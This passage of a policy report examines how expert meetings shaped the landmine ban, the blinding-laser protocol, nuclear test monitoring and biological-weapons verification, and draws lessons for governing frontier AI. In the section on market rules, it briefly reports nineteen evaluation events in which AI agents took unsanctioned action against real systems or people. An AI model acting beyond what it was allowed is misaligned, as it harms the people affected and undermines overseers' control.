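In February 1997, experts from 111 states met in Vienna for three days to discuss the Austrian draft. Almost all wanted more than the one year it allowed for destroying stockpiles. The draft also let any party request an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and a board of experts could order one within 24 hours. Walkling reported that no delegate supported any verification, but Maslen and Herby recall that some governments wanted a detailed system.

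Austria issued a second draft a month later. It gave states three years to destroy stockpiles and ten to clear minefields. The CCW's definition covered only mines "primarily" designed to explode near a person, and the draft dropped that word. The ICRC had feared that governments would claim some other primary purpose for their mines.

Germany hosted a two-day meeting in Bonn in April solely on verification and wrote a paper setting out options. Experts from 121 states disagreed over whether the treaty was arms control, which needs inspections, or humanitarian law, for which a clear prohibition mattered most. They did not resolve the question, but the coalition's decision to give it a separate meeting kept it from holding up the other articles.

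About 155 states attended a conference in Brussels in June, and 97 of them signed a declaration that sent Austria's third draft to a diplomatic conference in Oslo and reaffirmed the deadline. Only states that supported the declaration could vote in Oslo, and all others could attend only as observers.

The diplomatic conference opened in Oslo on 1 September and had at most three weeks to finish. It took its rules from the conference that wrote the 1977 Protocols, so two-thirds of the participants could decide an issue if consensus failed. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments, according to Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997).

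The United States had only observed in Vienna but joined the Oslo talks as a full participant. It wanted to keep mines in Korea and in certain anti-tank systems, and to be able to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. African states made up about a third of the participants and opposed exceptions, which was enough to block a two-thirds majority for the American proposals. The United States withdrew from the talks before the other states could vote its proposals down.

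The conference never voted, but because it could have, the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, could look for the majority view and did not need wording that nobody would oppose. Delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 121 governments signed it in Ottawa in December, 14 months after Axworthy's speech. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*.

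### What the speed cost

The United States, Russia and China stayed outside the treaty. Some delegates in Oslo thought concessions to the United States would have been pointless because Russia and China would not sign any clear ban. The treaty's verification is also modest, relying mainly on governments' own reports and possible fact-finding missions.

Maslen and Herby reply that no major humanitarian treaty has had universal support from the start. Some states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on poison gas, yet the vast majority observed it. But when a major power stays out of a treaty, the states that joined can become less committed to it. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

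It is also unclear how much of the speed came from the coalition and how much from the subject. Human Rights Watch credits a common purpose, voting, firm deadlines and openness to civil society. But it was trying to persuade states to leave the CCW, and it drew these lessons from three processes that all produced treaties, so its sample includes no failed coalitions. Landmines were also an unusually easy subject for experts, because the weapon was old and simple, its effects were well known, and a complete ban needs no threshold.

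### Could a coalition make rules for frontier AI?

A country that joined the landmine treaty gave up its mines and cleared its fields, so its people were safer even if Russia stayed out. Frontier AI is different because developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so a country with no such developer has nobody to supervise if it promises to supervise frontier training.

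A single major power outside an agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence could defeat its purpose, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal with a full draft treaty, makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council. A rule on incident reporting would be useful even if only some countries joined. Still, a coalition cannot count on either power taking part. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes even a grand agreement between the European Union and the United States as unfeasible for now, though it describes a later "club" of democracies as promising.

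One reply is that countries without frontier developers have other kinds of power. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes "demand-side governance", in which importing countries would set safety conditions for AI systems in their markets through tools such as certification, insurance and procurement rules. The think tank argues that states that control large markets, digital infrastructure, financial systems or public purchasing have substantial leverage. It mentions Brazil and South Africa as large markets and the United Arab Emirates as an investor in infrastructure. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* adds technical standards and energy to the list.

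The argument is strongest where a developer would have to change the model itself to satisfy a large market. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether European rules have this effect. Some say a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. Others say the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and that companies will not want to pay for a different version in each market. If the second view is right, a coalition of buyers could raise safety standards even in countries that never joined it.

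So far, most of these states have made little use of whatever leverage they have. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. This may reflect a lack of coordination more than a lack of power, since a small market acting alone has good reason to fear that companies will skip it.

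Infrastructure may give a country less leverage than it appears to. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the talks in which Washington pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. ASML depends on American parts, software and licences, so cutting off supplies to the United States would have hurt the Netherlands at least as much.

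Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that a smaller power has real leverage only if the larger power lacks an easy substitute and stands to lose more, and the smaller power can survive retaliation. A coalition of importers might meet the first two conditions better than the Netherlands did alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others collectively have enough capital, technology and market scale to matter. Surviving retaliation is harder, since many of these countries rely on the United States for both security and AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) regards deliberate alignment with either the United States or China as the most coherent strategy for many middle powers.

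Market rules also don't cover what happens before a sale. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An importing country's certificate would not have covered those tests. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists five pillars of the Strategic Foresight Group's proposed compact. Importers could start two of them, an exchange of incident reports and an insurance scheme, largely on their own. But another pillar would require independent approval before the release of the most dangerous scientific models, and that probably needs the cooperation of the country where the developer works.

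A coalition therefore looks suitable for the expert stage and for rules on sale and use. Its experts could agree on a definition of a serious incident, a common reporting form and conditions for public contracts, while American and Chinese specialists attend as observers. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests something similar for its proposed protocol, which a core group could adopt first and others could join later. Rules on training would need the United States and China as well.

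### Signs that a mandate is failing

Extending an expert group's work is not a bad sign if the group gets a new task. The ICRC's government experts met again in 1972 because they had complete drafts to examine. In July 2022, by contrast, the CCW's expert group recommended continuing under its existing mandate, and its members could not agree whether to meet for ten or twenty days the following year.

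A mandate with no end date is another warning sign, since nobody has to explain why the work is unfinished. But an end date does not help much if the mandate is vague about what the group must produce. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2021) objected to a proposed mandate for a "normative framework" on autonomous weapons because the term might or might not mean a treaty. The campaign expected two more years of talk, after which states could disagree about whether the group had delivered what they had asked for.

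The easiest sign to miss is a mandate that doesn't name who will receive the experts' text. In the Ottawa process, Austria revised its draft treaty for the Brussels conference, delegates there forwarded it to the Oslo conference, and delegates in Oslo finished the treaty and sent it to Ottawa for signature. Without a named recipient, the experts may write a good text that no government is obliged to consider.

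## Choosing the technical, government and humanitarian experts

Once a convener has a mandate, it has to decide whom to invite. Expert meetings on weapons have usually included government experts sent by states, technical experts who know the technology, and humanitarian experts who know what happens to the people it harms. Each group knows things the others don't, but each can also distort the text.

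### What each group contributes

A government expert knows what her ministry will accept, which may save days of drafting. But she may have instructions to prevent any rule, and she can follow them simply by asking for more research.

Technical experts can establish what a system does and correct its makers' claims. In the early 1990s, for example, articles on military lasers tended to mention only temporary dazzling. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, points out that a laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will inevitably blind permanently at a shorter one. But the people who know a weapon best often work for its makers or buyers, and even if they are honest, they may see its present design as the only practical one.

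Surgeons, relief workers and victims' organisations know how an injury affects someone's life years later, which engineers and diplomats rarely see. But they often come to the meeting already wanting a rule, and may choose the most alarming evidence to support it. When the ICRC campaigned against blinding lasers, it put an effective picture on the cover of its brochure, but the soldiers in it had been blinded by gas in the First World War.

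A convener is unlikely to find experts without such biases, so it needs a mix of people who can check one another. This went rather badly at two conferences in the 1970s and much better in a series of small meetings that began in 1989.

### Lucerne and Lugano

The ICRC held the first conference in Lucerne from 24 September to 18 October 1974 to examine weapons that might cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. About 150 experts from some fifty countries attended, according to *Conference of Government Experts on Weapons* (1974). The World Health Organization (WHO), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), liberation movements and a confederation of former prisoners of war also sent representatives.

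The experts at Lucerne disagreed so much that most of them wanted a second conference. In Kalshoven's *The conference of government experts on the use of certain conventional weapons* (1976), the Dutch rapporteur explains that merely repeating the first would have been useless. The second conference therefore dealt only with weapons that someone had proposed, or might propose, to ban or restrict. It met in Lugano for a month in early 1976, with experts from 43 states.

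The UN Secretary-General's report *Armas incendiarias y otras armas convencionales determinadas* (1976) describes the main division as between 21 states that wanted broad bans on several weapons and several militarily advanced states that thought the bans were unjustified or needed more study.

The dispute over rifle bullets shows how this division affected the technical work. The 21 states wanted to ban small-calibre bullets that deformed or tumbled inside the body, which they said happened because of the bullet's shape and speed. Critics replied that nobody had proved that shape and speed caused these effects. An Indonesian expert reported on tests that fired two calibres of bullet into blocks of soap from 50 to 1,000 metres away, and Japan submitted experiments on bullets in water.

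A technical subgroup then tried to agree on a standard test. Two of its members, both from countries active in such testing, argued that the work would be complicated, would achieve little and might involve national security. The subgroup reached no conclusion and called for more research. One expert protested that there was already enough information for a ban and that the technical discussion was obscuring it.

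Both sides had a point. The sponsors had put a theory about wounds into a legal text before they could prove it, but the countries with the most test data had little reason to help them. Experts on frontier AI could easily face the same problem with companies' internal test results.

Medical evidence didn't settle the argument about napalm either. Opponents of a ban said nobody had shown that its burns caused more suffering than other burns or wounds. Most of the new studies at Lugano supported them, though some experts doubted the findings. In the debate on fragmentation weapons, one delegation argued that newer types were more humane because they killed fewer of their victims, although they caused more multiple wounds. Doctors can count deaths and wounds, but they can't determine from medical evidence how many extra wounds are as bad as one death.

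The experts came closest to agreement on weapons that injure with fragments doctors cannot find. Mexico and Switzerland first proposed to ban weapons whose fragments doctors could not detect with their usual methods. After criticism and an Australian amendment, they limited the ban to weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

A UN conference completed the work in 1979 and 1980. It adopted the CCW as a framework treaty, to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) records how far each proposal got.

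| Weapon | What the experts disputed in 1976 | Result in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments invisible to X-rays | Whether X-rays should be the only test | A ban (Protocol I) |
| Mines and booby traps | Which minefields armies must record | Restrictions (Protocol II) |
| Napalm and other incendiary weapons | Whether burns are worse than other wounds | Restrictions, mainly to protect civilians (Protocol III) |
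| Small-calibre bullets | Which bullets wound most and how to test them | A resolution |
| Fuel-air explosives, fragmentation weapons and flechettes (small darts) | Death rates, multiple wounds and military value | No agreement |

Many hospitals could apply the X-ray rule's test, and few armies seem to have wanted the weapons it banned. Mines were far more useful to armies, but the experts started from a proposal by France, the Netherlands and Britain, so at least three military powers could accept its limits. Four Nordic states submitted a draft resolution on protecting soldiers from incendiary weapons, but the conference only took note of it. Experts had put much effort into comparing soldiers' wounds, but apart from the X-ray rule, little of that work reached the treaty.

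### The blinding laser meetings

Sweden had already raised blinding lasers as a future weapon at Lucerne and Lugano, according to Stop Killer Robots (2014). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments considered such weapons science fiction, and a few that were interested in having them opposed the wording. The ICRC began monitoring military journals, found signs that armies were developing the weapons, and decided to consult experts.

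It held four meetings between June 1989 and April 1991, which lasted only eleven days in total. The participants changed with the question:

- In June 1989, laser and military specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers considered whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in quantity, whether they would usually blind people and whether the law already prohibited this.
- In mid-1990, a smaller group of specialists in lasers and the eye studied the technical and medical details.
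- In November 1990, doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. States that opposed any rule had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.
- In April 1991, 37 government officials from 22 countries discussed law and policy with six of the scientists. The officials attended in a personal capacity.

The ICRC (1994) later summarised the findings. Lasers then under development could permanently blind a person a kilometre or more away. The beam was silent and invisible, and aiming was fairly easy because a soldier could widen the beam to about half a metre at that distance. Goggles would stop only a few known wavelengths, and doctors could not repair a damaged retina.

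The experts also expected almost everyone who was blinded to suffer severe depression, often for many years. Eye injuries had risen from 0.5% in the nineteenth century to between 5% and 9% in the Vietnam War. The experts estimated that serious eye damage might make up 25% to 50% of all casualties if armies blinded people deliberately. This estimate was the weakest finding because it was a forecast about a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle, but the case for a rule did not depend on it.

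The military finding caused more trouble for the drafters. A laser that can destroy an enemy's optical sensors can also destroy eyes, so an army could own a blinding weapon and call it an anti-sensor weapon. Even ordinary range-finders could blind people if soldiers misused them.

At the last meeting, the officials disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding soldiers, but the vast majority favoured a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol. American military lawyers had concluded that deliberate blinding was lawful. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, but the troops did not use them.

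### From the findings to a protocol

The ICRC published the full reports in 1993 and sent them to all states. That year, France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of landmines, and Sweden pressed other governments until the preparatory documents also left room for a new protocol. In January 1995, the chairman of the preparatory government experts proposed three short articles. They prohibited blinding people with lasers as a method of warfare and using lasers "primarily designed to blind", but exempted accidental blinding from legitimate laser use. Twenty-five countries supported a protocol. Only the United States opposed it, but that was probably enough to block it, because the review conference was likely to require consensus.

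American policy changed within eight months. In the spring, the Chinese company Norinco marketed a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, while the US Army was preparing to buy a laser mounted on a rifle. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, the secretary announced a ban on the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and said he supported negotiations. The expert meetings had supplied the evidence, but changing the American position also required campaigners and politicians.

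The review conference in Vienna set aside only four half-days for lasers, and a few delegations settled the hardest article informally one evening. The conference adopted the laser protocol, Protocol IV, on 13 October 1995. According to SIPRI, this was one of the conference's two main tasks. It did not complete the other, revising the landmine rules. *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (Acronym Institute, 1998) reproduces the ICRC's announcement that the protocol had taken effect on 30 July 1998. The protocol was the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since governments prohibited exploding bullets in 1868.

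The final text prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind permanently. American delegates thought "specifically designed" alone covered a weapon with several functions if one was to blind people, but the French delegates thought it covered only weapons with no other function. The ICRC persuaded the conference to resolve the misunderstanding by writing the American meaning into the article.

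The protocol has gaps. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Armies must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with other lasers, yet the text exempts incidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment, such as binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption cannot cover deliberately blinding the person who holds them, which is sensible, but the drafters could have made it explicit.

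Delegates also overruled the medical experts on how to define blindness. Professor Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that the standard scale measures blurred vision, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. He recommended describing the disability instead. A few delegations insisted on a number to establish whether someone had violated the protocol. The final article contains both a description and the figure 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what others can see at 200. Delegates knew that the scale was unsuitable but kept it because it was the only internationally recognised one. Negotiators on AI could be tempted to adopt a familiar benchmark for the same reason.

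Even so, practice changed quickly. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product.

### Why the laser ban worked

The ban concerned one narrow type of weapon, so armies could keep the range-finders and targeting lasers they relied on. The injury was easy to recognise and impossible to cure. Armies could easily give up the weapon because they had other ways to stop enemy soldiers. The timing also helped, since companies had begun to offer the weapons for sale but no army depended on them. The ICRC later tried to use medical criteria to judge weapons in general, but dropped the project after the United States and other governments strongly resisted.

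Frontier AI as a whole meets few of these conditions. The same model may help one person repair software and another attack it, so its designers' intentions are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Companies already sell these models, and they and their governments could lose a great deal if training were limited. The feared harms range from fraud to a loss of human control, and no single measurement covers them all.

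Some narrower rules come closer. Reporting serious incidents would cost developers relatively little, and investigators can usually confirm a death or a hospital shutdown. A ban on AI models specifically designed to help people make biological weapons should also cost them little, because few legitimate companies would want to sell one. But the ban would not cover a general-purpose model that had acquired the same ability without anyone intending it, and for AI this gap could matter more than the ban itself.

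### Humanitarian experts for harm that has not happened

Most of the harm feared from frontier AI has not happened yet, so there are few victims to consult. Similarly, in 1990 the ICRC's doctors and psychiatrists had no soldiers blinded in battle by the new lasers to study, so they drew on what they knew of blindness and other war injuries. The convener of an AI consultation could likewise look for people who have dealt with the closest existing harm.

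Public health specialists know how quickly an epidemic can fill hospitals, which matters if AI makes biological attacks easier. They also have experience counting cases whose cause is uncertain, so they could help define a serious incident. Disaster relief workers can describe what a town needs after a week without electricity or clean water, whether the cause was a storm or a cyberattack. If the mandate covers military AI, the convener should invite doctors who have worked in wars.

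People affected by current incidents should also take part. A hospital manager whose systems went down after an attack would know which authority she called and how long it took to answer, and the drafters of a reporting rule need that information. There are precedents. Former prisoners of war had a representative at Lucerne, and the Blinded Veterans Association supported the laser ban.

Relief workers can describe the consequences of a power grid collapse, but they have no special knowledge of how likely an AI model is to cause one. People with recent injuries may also draw the discussion towards present harms and away from larger future ones. The convener can reduce both problems by asking humanitarian experts about consequences and leaving estimates of likelihood to the technical experts.

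### Hearing companies without letting them decide

An expert stage on frontier AI needs people from the companies that build the models. They see test results and failures before anyone outside does, and they know which safety measures are practical. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed experts on the actors in AI governance for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research report from Geneva. Companies came last across the characteristics surveyed, largely because of concerns about profit, secrecy and accountability, although they hold essential knowledge. The report recommends favouring people who develop models over policy staff.

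An engineer should declare her employer, her shares and whether company lawyers reviewed her evidence. A rule that could delay a release could also affect the value of her shares. Academics should declare company grants, consulting fees and free access to models, and government experts should declare investments and job offers. The convener should publish these declarations before the first meeting.

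Declarations of interest are not enough. Company staff should give evidence, answer questions and comment publicly on drafts, but they should leave before the experts choose the wording. They shouldn't chair meetings, pay for them or write the report. Even an observer can have a great deal of influence. Kalshoven notes that the WHO's observer at Lugano wrote the working group's report.

One objection is that experts may write unworkable rules if nobody from industry is present. The laser talks partly support this. Britain was reasonably concerned that soldiers using range-finders would face war crimes charges, and a text that ignored this might have failed. But states with an interest in lasers helped write the exemption, which ended up covering lasers aimed at optical equipment. It would be safer for companies to explain the problem and for others to write the exemption.

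A convener that gives seats to executives first can leave out other groups, as a dispute in July 2026 shows. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose 44 members include the chief executives of Qualcomm, Vodafone and FedEx, according to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, also lists heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. He reports that the commission lacks civil society, academics and the American and Chinese governments.

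Nearly fifty organisations and individuals signed ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They objected to the "apparent absence of meaningful" representation for civil society and academia, and asked for independent participation within the commission. They also complained that many AI processes invite such groups only to observe, or to comment after others have set the priorities. AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission*, by contrast, lists civil society among the groups it brings together. Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs* (2026) had pointed out in April that UN member states had endorsed the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in AI governance.

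In the ITU's defence, the commission cannot make rules. Much of its work concerns access to AI and the internet, where executives can commit money and equipment. But it also plans to examine how much intervention responsible AI requires, and some members run companies that would be subject to it. Most chief executives are also not technical experts on frontier models. The commission therefore has plenty of corporate authority but may lack both engineers who test models and people who deal with the harm AI causes.

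### A specimen seating plan

A convener preparing rules on frontier AI could divide 44 seats like this. The final laser meeting in 1991 was about the same size, with 43 people, but only six of them were scientists.

| Experts | Seats | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts from the United States and China | 2 | Most leading developers work there |
| Government experts from six other states with major AI companies, chip makers or data centres | 6 | Their governments would enforce many of the rules |
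| Government experts from sixteen other states, at least four each from Africa, Asia and Latin America | 16 | Their people use imported models and bear some of the risk |
| Independent evaluators and researchers | 8 | They can check company evidence |
| Engineers from four competing developers, two American and two Chinese | 4 | They know about unreleased models and can challenge one another |
| Public health specialists | 2 | They can estimate the effects of an epidemic and help to define incidents |
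| Disaster relief specialists | 2 | They know what happens when essential services fail |
| Specialists in conflict medicine | 2 | They know how attacks affect patients and hospitals |
| People affected by AI incidents, or organisations that work with them | 2 | They know how reporting fails in practice |

Government experts hold 24 seats, a narrow majority, because their ministries will have to accept the result. Each participating state has one seat, so no delegation can outnumber another, as some did in 1971. But 24 governments cannot speak for the rest, so the convener would have to open a later session to every state, as the ICRC did in 1972.

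The technical and humanitarian experts should meet first, as such experts did before the officials' meeting on lasers, and publish their evidence. All 44 experts could then discuss what a rule should cover. A drafting group of five government experts, two independent technical experts and two humanitarian experts would write the rule's elements. The company engineers would have two weeks to comment publicly on the draft, and the drafting group would have to answer in writing.

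## Agreeing on the technical facts before drafting

The landmine ban raised few scientific questions, but a rule is harder to write when others must check from a distance whether states are obeying it. Negotiators then need to know what a violation looks like, how small a violation the instruments can detect, and how often innocent activity will look like a violation. Without that knowledge, nobody can refute a government that dislikes the treaty and calls it unenforceable.

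Expert groups have tried to supply this knowledge for nuclear tests and biological weapons. The group on nuclear tests designed much of a monitoring network that still operates. The biological weapons group's work went into a draft treaty, but the negotiations collapsed.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on nuclear tests. Tests in the air or the ocean were fairly easy to detect. But a test deep underground leaves no radioactive debris on the surface, so monitors can detect it only by its seismic waves, which are similar to those from earthquakes.

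President Eisenhower proposed that experts study the problem. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused because he considered a test ban a political matter, not a scientific one, but he agreed a month later. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet Union saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat with its scientists. The United States instead wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, and its only diplomats there were three fairly junior observers.

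The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They relied on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The Western scientists wanted at least five stations to record this movement clearly. Small explosions produce faint signals, so the size of the network depended on the smallest explosion the experts wanted to identify.

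Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. Both sides accepted a system based on Penney's plan but did not agree on who could order an inspection. The next day, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin in October.

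Politics affected even the technical sessions. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Scoville writes that Soviet delegates resisted the use of aircraft to collect radioactive debris, and he attributes their resistance to fear of spying. After several weeks they accepted flights by a country's own aircraft with foreign observers on board. The dispute over detecting sound waves in the air ended much faster. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of past tests, and the Soviet side accepted their conclusions with minor changes.

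For underground tests, the experts had data from a single explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in 1957 called Rainier.

### What the new data did

The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959, its chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the new data indicated the network would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the Rainier test.

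Critics complained that the Geneva experts had ignored deliberate cheating. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could weaken a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

The Panel on Seismic Improvement, a group of American scientists, looked for ways to strengthen the network without adding manned stations. It recommended 100 instruments at each station instead of ten, and extra unmanned stations in earthquake zones. But the Soviet delegates would not consider the Hardtack data, because the instruments differed from those that the Geneva experts had specified. They also asked why a country that wanted a treaty was inventing ways to evade it. A technical working group met in late 1959, but the three countries ended up issuing separate statements. In 1963 the three governments banned tests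 in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

The corrections of 1959 were also badly wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear explosions would occur each year in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network, which nobody built, would have been about ten times better than what the United States was asking for in 1963.

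A treaty based on the knowledge of the time could also have been unfair. In 1960 both sides were prepared to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, though they disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. American experts converted magnitude (*m*) into explosive yield in kilotons (*Y*) with a formula based on Nevada data:

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

An early estimate equated a seismic magnitude of 4.75 with a nuclear explosion of about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put the figure at about 10 kilotons for Nevada and only 2.5 for the main Soviet test site, where the rock transmits seismic waves differently. The same magnitude limit would therefore have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United States.

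Better seismology would not have settled the whole test ban dispute. Scientists can estimate how many suspicious events will remain unexplained each year, but a government has to decide how many it will accept. Richards and Zavales argue that technical experts were repeatedly asked to make that political judgment in test ban debates.

### Twenty years of trials

Seismologists continued to meet occasionally. After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts as such a group in July 1976, almost eighteen years before the treaty negotiations that would use its work.

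The group had to specify a global network of seismic stations, the communications between them, and the centres that would process their data. It did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable. North and Stead write in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that more than 50 countries took part over the next twenty years, and that every report and procedure required unanimous agreement.

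Unlike the 1958 conference, the group could test its ideas on real earthquakes. In its first global trial in 1984, stations mainly sent brief measurements over a telex system that weather services used. In the second trial in 1991, they also sent recordings of the seismic waves, which centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed separately. Reconciling the four sets of results was so complicated that the group decided a single centre would be better. The third trial began in January 1995 with one centre, in Arlington. That centre catalogued 99,212 events in five years and then handed over to a permanent centre in Vienna.

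Governments began to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994. Under the negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, diplomats were to take the group's work into account. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the diplomats "drew heavily" on it. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, so he is hardly neutral, but the treaty supports this account. It provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, much like the network that was already being tested. The total of 170 is also roughly what Penney had proposed in 1958.

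The treaty also separates the technical work from the political judgment. The centre in Vienna collects and analyses the data, but each government decides for itself whether a country has tested a bomb. The scientists therefore do not have to accuse any country, and a state cannot easily dismiss the data as someone else's opinion.

The group's progress still depended on politics. Some governments had long objected to sending continuous recordings in real time, and agreed only during the rapid political changes of the early 1990s. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three. The experts solved the monitoring problem, and the network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some have not.

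### Twenty-one measures for biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The gap looked serious by 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons programme. The convention's parties set up a group of government experts, usually known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint".

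VEREX met four times between March 1992 and September 1993, for about two weeks each time. In the first session, delegations proposed 21 measures:

- Twelve were off-site, including declarations by governments, satellite surveillance, and monitoring of scientific publications.
- Nine were on-site, including interviews, visual inspections, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments.

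The experts then assessed each measure against six criteria in their mandate. The most important was probably whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted activity. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a country may legally keep dangerous microbes for medical research. Other criteria covered cost, the quality of the information a measure provided, and the risk to companies' trade secrets. The Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised trade secrets.

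In its *Report* (1993), the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts agreed that no single measure could determine whether a country was breaking the convention. Some combinations might do better, and the group examined five examples, such as combining declarations with satellite images and visual inspections. But it stressed that the examples were not a proposed system, because designing one was outside its mandate. The group concluded by consensus that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention.

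Nearly every government could accept that conclusion because it left the hardest questions open. The experts did not estimate how likely any combination was to catch a violator. They also deferred the protection of trade secrets and national security, which they said needed more work.

In 1994 the parties created a second group to draft proposals for "a legally binding instrument", including measures from the VEREX report where appropriate, according to the mandate in Dando and Whitby (2025). It held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The final rolling text still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022). The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also chaired VEREX, offered a compromise text in 2001. The United States rejected it that summer and the negotiations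 collapsed.

The American government said the protocol would be ineffective. It also worried about secrets in its own biodefence programme, and the American drug and biotechnology industries feared that inspections would expose commercial information. Two trial inspections were unlikely to reassure them. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the negotiations as diplomats, add that other major powers shared some of these concerns. Several other states had criticised Tóth's compromise.

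VEREX had shown that some measures could be useful, but not that they would work well enough to justify the intrusion. The United States could therefore hold its position without contradicting any of VEREX's findings, so it would be too simple to say that politics defeated sound science. Repeated trial inspections in many countries might have made the American position harder to defend, or they might have shown that the critics were right.

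### Two scientific assessments of AI

Two international expert bodies already assess the evidence on frontier AI, but neither has a mandate like that of VEREX or the Group of Scientific Experts.

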